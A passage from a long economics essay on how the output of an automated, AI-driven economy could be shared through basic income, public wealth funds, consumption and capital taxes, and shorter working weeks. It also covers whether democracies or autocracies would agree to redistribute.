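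Participants used the extra time mainly for leisure, not for childcare, study or exercise. The researchers asked about 35 features of job quality and found that the payments did not lead to better jobs. Participants reported feeling better in the first year, but this effect had disappeared by the second. By contrast, Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, found that large lottery prizes made Swedes more satisfied with their lives for more than a decade. The difference may be because lottery winners can keep their money for life, while participants in the experiment knew their payments would stop.

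In all these studies, a few people receive money while the lives of those around them stay the same. Alaska, by contrast, has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from its investment fund since 1982. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, Jones and Marinescu (2022) compared Alaska with a weighted average of other states that resembled it before the dividend began. They found no effect on the share of people with jobs, but the share working part time rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17 percent.

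If Alaskans had reacted to their dividend like Swedish lottery winners, the share of people with jobs would have fallen by about 1.7 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu think the state avoided this because people spent the money locally and so created work for others. Earlier research on local spending suggests this would raise the share by about one point, offsetting more than half of the loss. Employment also held up better in businesses that serve local customers than in those that sell elsewhere, as this explanation predicts, though the evidence is only suggestive. The dividend, about $3,900 a year for an average family, may also be too small to make people give up their jobs.

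### Why the results may not predict a world of shared capital

These payments are small compared with what equal ownership of an automated economy would provide. In the automated village with equal ownership, each person received nine times as much from property as from work. In the OpenResearch experiment, people received $12,000 a year, about a third of what the $50 group earned and received from other sources. Running more trials may not solve this problem. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) counts at least 122 US pilots between 2017 and 2025, which paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people, an average of at most about $12,000 per person over a whole pilot.

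Extrapolating from these studies to much larger payments gives very different answers. If each extra dollar a year reduced earnings by 50 cents, as it did among American lottery winners, someone earning $35,000 would stop working at a dividend of $70,000. Participants in the OpenResearch experiment cut their own earnings by about 16 cents per dollar. At that rate, the same person would keep working until the dividend reached about $219,000. Neither calculation is reliable, because people's behaviour may change suddenly once they no longer need a job to pay for housing and food.

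How long the payments last also matters. A temporary payment gives less reason to stop working than a permanent one, because a 30-year-old who leaves a career for three years may find it hard to return. But someone might use a temporary payment to take a break at a convenient time and catch up later.

Wages would probably change too. Recipients in these studies could still earn as much per hour as before, which gave them a reason to stay in work. If automation lowered wages, that reason would weaken. The offsetting effect in Alaska might also be smaller in a highly automated economy, because machines would produce much of what people bought with their dividend. Friends would have more free time, and unemployment might lose some of its stigma. Most of these differences suggest that people with a secure income would work less than the studies imply.

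### AI and the length of the working week

So far, the people who use AI most have not gained much free time. In *AI and the Extended Workday*, Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) analysed one-day diaries from 124,385 Americans between 2004 and 2023, excluding the technology industry. They measured each occupation's exposure to AI by comparing descriptions of its tasks with AI patents. After ChatGPT appeared, people in occupations at the 75th percentile of exposure worked 3.75 hours more a week relative to those at the 25th percentile. They also spent less time relaxing, socialising and travelling.

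The economists propose three causes. First, AI makes an hour of work more productive, so working longer is more worthwhile. Second, it helps employers monitor staff. When many people began working from home in 2020, hours rose more in occupations exposed to AI monitoring. Third, workers with little bargaining power receive too little of the gain to afford more time off. The increase in hours was largest where a few employers dominated local hiring or where strong competition forced firms to pass the savings on to customers.

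An extra 3.75 hours is nearly a tenth of a normal working week, which seems too much to attribute to ChatGPT in its first year, when many people in exposed jobs hardly used it. These jobs also changed in other ways after the pandemic, for example when offices reopened. Over the whole period since 2004, the difference between workers with high and low exposure was 2.25 hours, and about half that when the economists compared workers within the same occupation. Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study, which observed actual chatbot users, found no significant change in hours.

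In the Danish study, more than 80 percent of users put the time they saved into other work tasks, and fewer than 10 percent used it for breaks or leisure. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye (2026) describe a similar pattern in *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, based on eight months at an American technology company with about 200 employees. People who used AI took on tasks that others used to do and worked during breaks and in the evening, often without being asked. We can't tell from one company how common this is, but some managers plan to use the saved time for more work. Michael Manos, chief technology officer of the data company Dun & Bradstreet, told Fortune that AI had cut eight hours of work to two, and that he could now get 20 hours' worth of work instead.

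Some employers have chosen shorter hours. *Work Time Reduction via a 4-Day Workweek Finds Improvements in Workers' Well-Being* (Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and colleagues, 2025) followed 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in six countries through six-month trials of a four-day week at full pay. Before the trials, the organisations spent about two months cutting unnecessary meetings and other wasted time. Employees' working week fell by about five hours on average. They reported less burnout, better mental health and more job satisfaction than 285 employees at 12 companies that kept their normal hours. Those whose hours fell most also improved most.

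In the British part of these trials, 56 of 61 organisations decided to continue with the four-day week, and revenue held steady at those that supplied figures. All the organisations had volunteered, so they probably expected shorter hours to suit them. A hospital ward or a shop that must stay open would have to hire more people to cover the lost hours.

A company that moves from five equal days to four needs 25 percent more output per hour to produce as much as before. Danish chatbot users in 2024 saved only about 3 percent of their time. Newer AI agents can save far more time in some jobs. In those jobs, employers can afford to give workers an extra day off at full pay if they are willing to give up the extra output.

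## Ways of sharing what machines produce

A four-day week at full pay shares the output of machines as free time. Governments can also share income, ownership, services or computing power. These methods reach different people. Shorter hours, for example, help only people with jobs, while a payment to everyone also reaches people without jobs but does not change who owns the machines.

### Sharing income

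Suppose the village of 100 people introduces a basic income after automation has cut its labour share to 10 percent. The village now produces 300 units a year. Each of the ninety ordinary villagers receives 0.60 units and each of the ten owners receives 24.6. A 30 percent tax on all income raises 90 units, enough to pay every villager 0.9. Each ordinary villager keeps 0.42 units after tax and so ends up with 1.32, about twice what they had before automation. Each owner ends up with 18.1.

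The ninety gain less than the full payment because they also pay the tax. Together they receive 81 units and pay 16.2, so 64.8 units move to them from the owners. Each owner still has almost 14 times as much as each of the ninety.

A wage subsidy tops up what people earn. The main American one, the earned income tax credit, pays up to $8,231 in 2026 to a low earner with three or more children, but at most $664 to one without children. In the village, a subsidy that doubled everyone's wage would cost 30 units, a third as much as the basic income. However, it would give nothing to villagers who had lost their jobs, and employers could keep part of it by offering lower wages. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, cite a finding that governments should tie payments to work only if work has benefits, such as social ties, political stability and daily structure, that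 people overlook when deciding whether to take a job.

The table compares several policies in the village, assuming that none of them changes total output.

| Policy | Each of the ninety | Each owner | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 24.6 | 0.72 |
| 30% tax on wages, paid out equally | 0.60 | 24.6 | 0.72 |
| Subsidy that doubles wages, funded by a tax on capital income | 0.87 | 22.2 | 0.64 |
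| 30% tax on all income, paid out equally | 1.32 | 18.1 | 0.50 |
| Public fund that owns 30% of all capital and pays out its income equally | 1.32 | 18.1 | 0.50 |

The tax on wages redistributes nothing because all villagers earn the same wage, so each gets back exactly what they paid. In reality, wages differ, so a tax on them does redistribute money, but only money earned as wages.

### What $12,000 a year would cost

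The Census Bureau estimated that the United States had about 267 million adults in 2024. Paying each of them $12,000 a year would cost $3.2 trillion. That is about 10 percent of 2025 GDP (roughly $30.8 trillion) and 61 percent of federal revenue in fiscal year 2025 ($5.2 trillion).

As in the village, much of this money would return to the people who paid it. Personal income is about 80 percent of GDP, by Korinek and Lockwood's figures, so a flat tax of 13 percent on personal income would cover the cost. An adult with an income of $40,000 would pay $5,200 and gain $6,800 overall, while one with $200,000 would pay $26,000 and lose $14,000. Adults with incomes of about $92,000 would break even. The government could lower the tax by cutting existing benefits, but a disabled person who now receives $15,000 a year would lose $3,000 if the $12,000 payment replaced that benefit.

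If AI doubled the size of the economy, the same payment would cost only 5 percent of GDP, but it would also fall further behind average incomes. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) therefore consider tying a basic income to total output or the amount of capital.

### Sharing ownership

In the table, the public fund and the income tax give every villager the same income, but they differ in who owns the machines. Parliament can abolish a tax in one vote, which would give the owners their full income back. To undo the fund, Parliament would have to give away or sell property that belongs to everyone.

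Korinek and Lockwood see shared ownership as a form of insurance. If AI replaces most workers, the shares should earn more at the same time as wages and wage taxes shrink. If AI falls short of expectations, the shares earn little, but people still have their wages.

Alaska and Norway have both built large public funds from oil. Alaskans amended their constitution in 1976 to require the state to save at least a quarter of its mineral royalties in the Alaska Permanent Fund. The state may invest this money but not spend it. Legislators can spend the fund's earnings, but since 2018 a law has limited the yearly withdrawal to about 5 percent of the fund's average value in recent years. Part of the withdrawal pays for state services and part for a dividend, which is the same for every eligible resident, including children. People qualify after living in the state for a full calendar year.

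The legislature decides how to divide the money, so the dividend depends on politics as well as investment returns. It was $3,284 in 2022, including a one-off payment for energy costs, and $1,000 in 2025. The formula in an old law would produce larger dividends, but the state has not followed it since 2016.

Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78 percent, and the state also owns shares in oil fields and most of the oil company Equinor. The state puts its net income from oil and gas into the Government Pension Fund Global, which invests only abroad. The fund was worth about 21 trillion kroner at the end of 2025, or more than $350,000 for every Norwegian, and it owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares. Each year the government may spend roughly the fund's expected return after inflation, currently 3 percent of its value. This money goes into the national budget rather than directly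 to citizens, and pays for things like hospitals, schools and pensions, so people benefit according to which services they use.

Neither fund is large enough to replace wages. To pay every American adult $12,000 a year, a fund would need $64 trillion at Alaska's withdrawal rate or about $107 trillion at Norway's.

The two funds also had an advantage that an AI fund would lack, because the public already owned the oil and it could not move abroad. Shares in AI companies already have owners, so a government must buy them, accept them as gifts or take them. If it pays the market price, that price already includes the profits investors expect, and the public gains only what is left after the cost of raising the money. If the US government borrowed $1 trillion at 4 percent and earned 7 percent on shares, it would gain $30 billion a year, about $88 a person, and a stock market crash could wipe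 out many years of those gains.

Accounts for children spread ownership more slowly. Under a law passed in 2025, the federal government puts $1,000 into a "Trump Account" for each American child born between 2025 and 2028, and the account invests in US shares. At a return of 5 percent a year, $1,000 grows to about $2,400 by age 18. Families may add up to $5,000 a year, and if they add the full amount every year, the child would have about $143,000. Children who receive the same $1,000 can therefore end up with very different amounts. The programme also gives nothing to adults who lose their jobs now.

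A company can also give shares to its own workers. This raises the incomes of people at successful companies, but a cleaner who works for a contractor gets nothing, and an employee whose company fails can lose both their job and their savings. The method also becomes less useful as automation advances, because a company with ten employees can share its profits with only ten people.

People who are given shares may sell them. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for state companies in 1992, and many people who needed cash sold theirs cheaply to buyers who went on to control the companies. Growiec and colleagues conclude that "universal basic capital", a scheme that gives everyone rights to a share of capital income, would reduce inequality only if people could not transfer or accumulate those rights.

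### Sharing services, computing power and working time

Governments already provide some services free to everyone, such as schools, and they could add access to AI. Taxpayers would pay for it unless AI companies had to provide the access themselves. A free AI tutor or doctor could be worth a great deal to a poor family, but the family would still need money for expenses such as rent.

Computing power is an asset if people may sell it or rent it out, and a service if they may only use it themselves. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested in 2024 that everyone might receive a share of a future AI model's computing power, which they could use, resell or give away. Suppose each villager receives ten units of computing power, each of which can produce one unit of goods a year. A villager with no use for hers could rent it out for up to ten units of goods a year, as if she owned ten small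 machines. If she could only use it herself, it might be worth almost nothing to her.

Growiec and colleagues discuss another proposal, which would limit the number of robots and chips that companies can build. The state would auction building permits and pay the proceeds to citizens. Companies would find this harder to evade than a tax on profits because they would pay before they built anything. The original owners would still own the machines.

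Working time can be shared by law, by agreement with unions or with public money. Germany's short-time work scheme pays employees 60 to 67 percent of the net pay they lose when a company cuts hours instead of jobs. In the village, however, sharing the work equally divides only the 30 units of wages, not the 270 units of capital income. Owners bear part of the cost only if employers keep paying full wages for shorter hours.

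### Why taxes on wages will raise less

Public payments need revenue, and governments now get much of theirs from taxes on work. In fiscal 2025, about a third of US federal revenue came from payroll taxes and about half from the individual income tax, which falls largely on wages.

In the village, a 30 percent tax on wages raises 18 units before automation, or 18 percent of output. Afterwards it raises 9 units, only 3 percent of output, although the village is three times as rich. If the labour share had fallen only to 45 percent, the tax would raise 40.5 units, more than twice as much as before automation but only 13.5 percent of output.

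The government could raise the rate, but people work less when they keep less of their pay. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the most that a wage tax can raise, as a share of output, is

*s* / (1 + *εs*)

where *s* is the labour share and *ε* measures how strongly people respond. If *ε* is 0.5, a 1 percent fall in the share of pay that workers keep reduces work by half a percent. The maximum is then 46 percent of output when the labour share is 60 percent, and 9.5 percent of output when it is 10 percent. Taxes at all levels of US government now amount to about 25 percent of GDP. Once the labour share fell below about 29 percent, no tax on wages alone could raise that much. If people responded much less, with *ε* at 0.1, the threshold would still be about 26 percent.

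Governments have changed what they tax before. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, mentions the modern income tax of the early twentieth century and the later spread of value added tax, and notes that such responses to economic change sometimes came late.

**Consumption.** Korinek and Lockwood would mainly tax consumption while people still buy most of what the economy produces. With a 25 percent sales tax, $100 buys $80 worth of goods, whether the money came from wages, dividends or an inheritance. The tax therefore has the same effect as a 20 percent tax on wages combined with a one-time 20 percent tax on existing wealth. It does not discourage saving as long as the rate stays the same. Someone who saves the $100 for a year at 5 percent has $105, which buys $84 worth of goods, 5 percent more than she could have bought at first. A 20 percent tax on the return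 would have cut her gain to 4 percent.

Consumption taxes take a larger share of income from poor people, who spend most of what they have, but an equal payment to everyone can more than make up for this. The tax also falls on retired people who already paid income tax on their savings. High rates encourage evasion and lead people to do more for themselves, for example by washing dishes by hand instead of buying a dishwasher. Korinek and Lockwood would tax the return on capital only if such problems kept consumption taxes too low.

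A more basic difficulty is that the rich save most of their money. A village owner who receives 24.6 units and spends 4 pays tax only on the 4 and invests the rest in more machines. The rest is taxed if the owner or an heir eventually spends it. Until then, the family's share of the machines keeps growing.

**Land and other scarce resources.** A tax on land does not reduce the amount of land. The same is true of radio frequencies and satellite orbits, and Korinek and Lockwood think it may be true of some unique datasets. But Trammell and Patel point out that a tax on natural resources cannot exceed what the resources earn, or nobody would want to own them. Those earnings are at most about 5 percent of income, so even taking all of them would pay for only about half of the $12,000 basic income.

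Governments could also raise money to share by taxing monopoly profits. A company that would have built the same product for less profit has no reason to stop when the government taxes the excess. But that excess is hard to recognise. An AI company's huge profit may be the reward for a risk that ruined ten of its competitors, and taxing it heavily would then discourage future investors.

**Computing power.** A tax on chips makes data centres more expensive, so companies build fewer of them. A tax on tokens, the small units of text that an AI model produces, works like a sales tax if only households pay it. If businesses pay it too, they have less reason to use AI even where it would make production cheaper. Korinek and Lockwood therefore prefer to tax AI services that people buy for themselves. They accept one reason to tax robots while labour still has value, which is to steer inventors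 toward tools that help workers.

Further in the future, AI systems might use most output to build more AI, leaving little for human consumers. Sales taxes would then raise little, so Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI capital directly. They compare this to harvesting a growing tree, since a larger harvest now means a smaller tree later. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax is about 4 percent of the capital, the rate at which people are usually estimated to discount the future. Capital that would otherwise grow by 20 percent a year would still grow by about 15 percent after the tax. If people are less willing to wait for future gains, the best rate in the same example is about 11 percent. The calculation assumes that the government can still make the AI systems or their owners pay.

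### The dispute over taxing capital

Trammell and Patel think a progressive worldwide tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme after full automation. They accept that a flat consumption tax would do less damage to the economy. But it would not stop a few people from eventually owning all the capital, and they want ownership, and the power that comes with it, to stay widely spread. They also accept that a capital tax would do more harm after full automation than it does today, because it discourages saving, and lower saving permanently slows growth if machines can build machines without people.

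Albrecht objects that the tax would hurt workers for as long as wages still matter. He assumes savers insist on a certain after-tax return. If the government takes part of the return, they save less until capital is scarce enough to provide that after-tax return again. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, and their wages fall.

Suppose workers and owners each receive half of an economy's income, and savers want a return of 5 percent a year. The economy has 100 units of capital and produces 10 units of output, the square root of its capital. The government then taxes capital income at 20 percent and gives the revenue to workers.

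| Case | Capital | Output | Wages | Payment to workers | Workers' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 100 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Tax, owners save as before | 100 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Tax, owners insist on 5% after tax | 64 | 8 | 4 | 0.8 | 4.8 |

If Albrecht's assumption holds, the tax eventually leaves workers worse off, even though they receive all the revenue. They gain at first because the existing machines remain in use for a while, then lose as owners stop replacing those machines. Albrecht adds that the damage is greater when capital can easily replace labour, which Trammell and Patel expect of AI.

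The result depends largely on how savers behave. The middle case may be closer to the truth for people who already have more money than they can spend and would save it at almost any return. Trammell and Patel also suggest taxing large inheritances more heavily than other capital and giving every child a "baby bonus". They cite an estimate that about half of inherited wealth is money people left only because they died earlier than they had planned for. An inheritance tax should therefore discourage saving less than other capital taxes do.

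The objection also has less force once wages are negligible. Someone who has no wages and owns no capital is better off with any tax that pays for her income, even if it makes the economy smaller. Albrecht is therefore most convincing about the coming decades, while Trammell and Patel are writing about what follows. Until then, taxes on consumption and scarce resources are the better choices, and Albrecht acknowledges that they would remain possible even if labour's share of income fell to zero.

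Investors can also respond to a tax on capital by moving their money to countries that tax it less. They rarely have to ship a factory abroad, because they can build the next one there. A worldwide tax would prevent this capital flight but would not make people save more. Suppose an investor has $100 million in each of two countries, and one of them raises its tax. She then reinvests all her income from both countries in the one with the lower tax. If capital earns 5 percent a year, it takes more than eight years for the low-tax country to have twice as much of her capital as the other. If it earns 100 percent, as it might in a very fast-growing automated economy, the low-tax country has three times as much after one year.

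Trammell and Patel expect automation to make capital more mobile for other reasons too. Owners of equipment that quickly becomes obsolete have more chances to move, because they replace it more often. Robot factories need no skilled workers nearby, so they could operate in almost empty countries and perhaps at sea or in space. A country that attracted enough of them might become too powerful for others to punish for being a tax haven.

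For now, data centres need electricity, grid connections and permission to build, which limits where they can go. Governments have also cooperated on taxes before. In 2021, about 140 countries and territories agreed on a minimum tax of 15 percent for large multinational companies, but in January 2026 they exempted groups with US headquarters from its main rules. A country could also base a company's contribution on its sales there. Moving chips abroad would not reduce that contribution, because the company's customers would stay in the country.

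### Which policies would still work after full automation

Growiec and colleagues compared these policies in a single model, published in September 2026. In the model, production needs both physical capital, including chips and robots, and thinking, which people or AI can provide. The two are complements, so more thinking is of little use without machines to act on it.

As long as some essential thinking requires people, their work eventually becomes the bottleneck and keeps a substantial share of income. If AI can do all of this thinking, hardware becomes the bottleneck instead, because AI software can be copied onto any suitable machine. Hardware's share of income then approaches 100 percent, while the shares of workers and software approach zero.

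In Growiec and colleagues' comparison of policies, a tax on AI software, such as a token tax, can reduce inequality at first but becomes useless in the long run because software's share of income shrinks toward zero. Taxes on chips, robots or capital in general keep reducing inequality if the government pays out the revenue equally. Universal basic capital also reduces income inequality, and is the only policy they compare that makes ownership more equal. Taxes on consumption, land and energy help, but less reliably. They also expect capital owners to lobby against letting a basic income grow as fast as profits, whereas payments from shared capital would grow automatically.

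The model ranks policies but gives no amounts, so a government could not use it to set a tax rate. It also leaves out how people would change their saving, the point on which Albrecht disagrees with Trammell and Patel. The result for software holds only if its owners earn roughly what it contributes to production. If one company controlled the best AI model, it could charge hardware owners a high price to use it, and a tax on software would still be worthwhile.

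### What companies and legislators propose

Leaders of AI companies often promise to share the wealth. Elon Musk predicts a "universal high income" from the state, and according to the economist Noreena Hertz, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI wants to treat access to powerful AI almost as a right. Altman proposed an American Equity Fund in 2021. Each year, large companies would give it shares worth 2.5 percent of their value, landowners would pay 2.5 percent of the value of their land, and all adults would receive a distribution. If the companies issued new shares to pay, their original shareholders would own less than half after 28 years.

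In April 2026, OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* proposed a public wealth fund, higher capital gains taxes for top earners, corporate taxes on earnings from AI, and trials of a four-day week at full pay, according to The Decoder. By July the company was in early talks about giving the US government a 5 percent stake, and it wanted other AI companies to do the same, Axios reported in *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). The Next Web (2026) valued the stake at $42.6 billion. That is about $125 per American, or about $6 a year each if a fund paid out 5 percent annually.

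Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a much larger plan in June. His American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would make the largest AI companies transfer half of their shares to a public fund. McNeal (2026) reports in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* that the fund would be worth an estimated $7 trillion and pay a first dividend of 5 percent, or about $1,000 a person. Altman told Sanders that he also wanted the public to own part of AI companies but could not support 50 percent, according to Fortune (2026).

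Economists would call Sanders's plan a one-time tax on existing capital. In theory, such a tax does not harm investment if nobody expected it and nobody expects another. But investors would have good reason to suspect that another would follow, which is partly why Korinek and Lockwood consider such taxes impractical. Companies or their shareholders might also challenge the law as unconstitutional, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

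President Trump has discussed voluntary stakes instead. The government has already taken stakes in more than a dozen companies in other industries, according to the American Action Forum, a conservative-leaning think tank. One idea is to put AI shares into Trump Accounts, as eWeek reported in *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*. If the shares went only to children's accounts, most adults would receive nothing directly.

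Hertz mainly criticizes the company leaders for wanting to share returns but keep control. People would receive an allowance from an elite that still owned the chips, models and platforms. The village shows how a fund can share income without sharing control. If the fund takes 30 percent of everyone's capital, the ten owners still hold 63 percent and can outvote it on every decision. If it takes half, they hold 45 percent and can no longer decide alone.

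The fund in Sanders's bill would have voting rights and seats on company boards, and a seven-member commission would oversee it. McNeal reports that the commission could block decisions that hurt the public. This would move control from shareholders to the government, which also regulates those companies. Axios pointed out that even a 5 percent stake would give the government a financial interest when it decides whether to restrict an OpenAI model. If the stake were 50 percent, delaying a model for safety tests could reduce the dividend that millions of voters expect. Norway has less of this problem because its fund holds small stakes in thousands of companies, nearly all regulated by other governments.

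A national fund also does nothing for people in other countries. Hertz suggests an international fund to support people who lose their jobs in countries without leading AI companies. The largest AI and cloud companies would pay a small levy on their profits or use of computing power, and the money would go to the countries that automation hurt most. A country without leading AI companies could also tax the AI services its residents buy. It could do this without owning any part of the companies, but it would be taxing its own consumers, and the profits would still go abroad.

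## Whether voters and owners would agree to share

Sharing what machines produce would require a government to adopt at least one of these policies, and most of them would cost the machines' owners money. The argument's fifth premise is that a government could choose to share or not to. Ordinary people greatly outnumber owners, which should help them in a democracy. But owners have more money to spend on politics, and after full automation they would no longer need anyone else's work.

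### What a majority would vote for

*A Rational Theory of the Size of Government* (Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard, 1981) gives a reason for optimism. In its model, voters choose one tax rate for all income, and the government pays out the revenue equally. People with below-mean incomes gain from a moderate tax, but they don't vote for a 100 percent rate because people work less when taxes are high, which leaves less to share. Under majority rule, the person with the median income decides, since about half the voters want a higher rate than she does and half want a lower one.

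Suppose a tax at rate *t* costs the village of 100 people a fraction *t*²/2 of its total income. If the mean income is *m*, a villager with income *y* ends up with

(1 − t)·y + t·m − (t²/2)·m

This is highest when *t* = 1 − *y*/*m*, so the further the median voter's income is below the mean, the higher the tax she wants.

| Case | Mean income | Median income | Tax rate voters choose | Median income after tax and payment |
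|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 1 | 0.64 | 36% | 0.71 |
| After automation | 3 | 0.60 | 80% | 1.56 |
| After automation, milder fall in labour share | 3 | 1.53 | 49% | 1.89 |

If real voters behaved like this, a democracy would largely correct the bad outcome by itself, because people would vote to tax owners more as the owners' share of income grew.

American history doesn't fit the model well. By Census Bureau figures, median household income was about 84 percent of the mean in 1980 and is about 70 percent now. The formula implies that the tax rate should have nearly doubled, from 16 to 30 percent. Instead, the top federal income tax rate fell from 70 to 37 percent. Comparisons between countries don't fit the model much better. Peter Lindert's *Growing Public* (2004) describes a "Robin Hood paradox" in which governments redistribute least where incomes are most unequal.

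The model is better at explaining changes within countries. Lane Kenworthy and Jonas Pontusson found in *Rising Inequality and the Politics of Redistribution in Affluent Countries* (2005) that most rich countries redistributed more in the 1980s and 1990s as market incomes became more unequal. But this happened mainly because more people qualified for existing benefits, such as unemployment insurance, not because voters demanded new ones. Such benefits would do less for young people who never get a first job, since many programmes require a work history.

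People with below-average incomes may not vote for redistribution, for several reasons. Poor people vote less often than rich people, and many voters care more about other issues. Some hope to become rich themselves. Others do not know where they stand in the income distribution. Vladimir Gimpelson and Daniel Treisman (2018) found in *Misperceiving Inequality* that support for redistribution depends on how unequal people think their country is, which is often far from the truth. Correcting these beliefs may not be enough to raise support. In *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?*, Ilyana Kuziemko, Michael Norton and colleagues (2015) gave Americans accurate information about inequality. The participants became more concerned about it, but their support for most taxes and benefits hardly changed, partly because they distrusted the government. Support for the estate tax, however,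 doubled when people learned how few families pay it.

Automation would weaken some of these obstacles. A person whose work has no market value can hardly hope to get rich by working. Low turnout among the poor would also matter less, since the 10 owners could outvote the 90 ordinary villagers only if more than 80 of those villagers stayed home. But distrust of government might remain, and the model assumes that the government does what the median voter wants.

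### Why owners have made concessions

Most countries were not democracies when they industrialised, and their elites eventually gave the vote to people who would tax them. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that these elites did so because they feared revolution.

Suppose the ninety villagers could revolt and seize the machines. The fighting would halve output to 150 units, so a successful revolt would give each of them 1.67 units, and a failed one would leave them with nothing. With a 60 percent chance of success, each would receive 1 unit on average, compared with 0.60 after automation. The owners can prevent the revolt by giving each of the ninety another 0.4 units, which takes 36 of the owners' 246 units. If robot guards reduce the chance of success to 30 percent, revolting would bring each villager only 0.5 units on average, less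 than they already receive, so the owners can keep all 246.

The threat of revolt is usually temporary, because people can organise on a large scale only at certain times, such as during a recession or after a lost war. Owners could promise payments in a crisis and stop them afterwards. Giving people the vote makes the promise more credible, because voters can still set taxes after the crisis.

Some evidence supports this theory. In the Swing riots of 1830 and 1831, English farm workers destroyed threshing machines. *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck, 2015) found that constituencies near the riots elected more supporters of voting reform in 1831, a year before Parliament extended the right to vote. Workers could also pressure elites by refusing to work. In Belgium, a general strike in 1893 led parliament to give every adult man at least one vote.

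In the simplest version of the theory, elites always concede just enough to prevent revolution. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), which builds on Acemoglu and Robinson's work, acknowledges that such a model cannot explain real uprisings. Elites can misjudge how angry people are or how well their guards will fight, so cautious owners have a reason to share more than the minimum.

Automation could make strikes and revolts less threatening. The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho argues that AI could end the mutual dependence between elites and workers (*The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, 2025). Elites would then have no incentive to support a basic income, and might undo earlier reforms such as public education. Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely but extremely damaging outcome. This outcome would also require machines that can replace soldiers and police as well as office workers.

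### The comparison with oil states

Some oil states already get most of their money without needing much work from their citizens. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares an economy run by AI to these states. A government that lives off income taxes has a financial reason to build schools and roads, because educated people with good jobs pay more tax, while one that lives off oil needs only enough workers and infrastructure to extract and export it. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that earn their money from AI to also lose interest in investing in people. They think the effect would be stronger than with oil, because oil runs out and extracting it still requires some workers.

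They also argue that competition between countries would make sharing harder. A government that taxed AI companies to pay a basic income might fall behind one that let the companies spend the money on more computing power. To gauge how far this process has gone, they suggest tracking where tax revenue comes from. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30 percent of Norway's and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's.

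Oil states have treated their citizens very differently, however. *From Rents to Welfare* (Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were very poor around 1970, had long-serving autocrats, and later earned slightly over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea it fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to whether rulers faced a serious threat of popular revolt. Oman's sultan was fighting a left-wing rebellion when he began to expand public services. Saudi Arabia similarly announced about $130 billion in extra spending when uprisings spread through the Arab world in early 2011.

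These cases support Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, but they also show why it worries Drago and Laine. If autocrats share mainly because they fear revolt, better surveillance and armed drones could remove that reason. Payments can also lose their value without anyone abolishing them. In December 2010, Iran began paying almost everyone about $45 a month to make up for cuts in fuel and food subsidies, but inflation soon greatly reduced what the money could buy.

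Democracies have a better but imperfect record. Norway and Alaska saved much of their oil income in public funds, but Norway had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil. In Mongolia's 2008 election, the two main parties competed by promising every citizen cash from mining. The state borrowed against future mining income to make the payments and stopped them in 2012.

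Researchers also disagree about whether oil harms democracy. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) tracked countries for up to two centuries and found no general tendency for them to become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) argue in reply, in *The Big Oil Change*, that the harm began in the 1970s, when governments took over oil fields from foreign companies and could keep much more of the income.

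If Andersen and Ross are right, much depends on who receives the income from AI. Unlike the oil in most oil states, AI belongs mostly to private companies, which could lobby against any tax on it. But a government that depends on taxes from many competing companies is less free to ignore the public than one that owns a single source of income.

### Whether power depends on work

One essay in Drago and Laine's series argues that capital will matter more than ever after human-level AI. At present, money often fails to buy talent, because talented people are rare, hard to recognise and sometimes not interested in money. Jeff Bezos's space company Blue Origin started two years before SpaceX and had more money for most of its history, but SpaceX has been far more successful. Once companies can copy an AI engineer as good as the best human, anyone with enough money can buy that talent. People with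 talent but no money then lose their best way to gain wealth and influence. A basic income could prevent poverty in such a society but still leave the same families in charge permanently.

Trammell and Patel think redistribution should become easier, as long as democracy survives. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn partly to encourage them to work hard and start businesses, and this reason disappears when machines do both. If a tax reduced the village's output by only half as much as in the earlier example, the ninety would vote for a 100 percent rate. Trammell and Patel also follow Piketty in arguing that people consider income from capital, especially inherited capital, less deserved than wages.

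Recent tax history gives little support to this second argument. Sweden and Norway, both egalitarian democracies, abolished their inheritance taxes in 2004 and 2014. Voters may think inherited wealth is undeserved and still dislike taxing what parents leave to their children. Trammell and Patel's point about incentives is stronger, but it applies fully only after automation is complete. Even then, a tax on capital could reduce saving or drive investment abroad, which they consider the main practical obstacle.

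They also argue that people can have power without being useful workers, because the ability to cause destruction is a source of power too. AI may give many more people the means to do serious harm, for example with biological weapons. Trammell and Patel hope societies can find ways to keep real power widely shared without anyone having to threaten a catastrophe. They compare this to exercise, since people used to stay fit through physical work and started going to the gym when that work disappeared.

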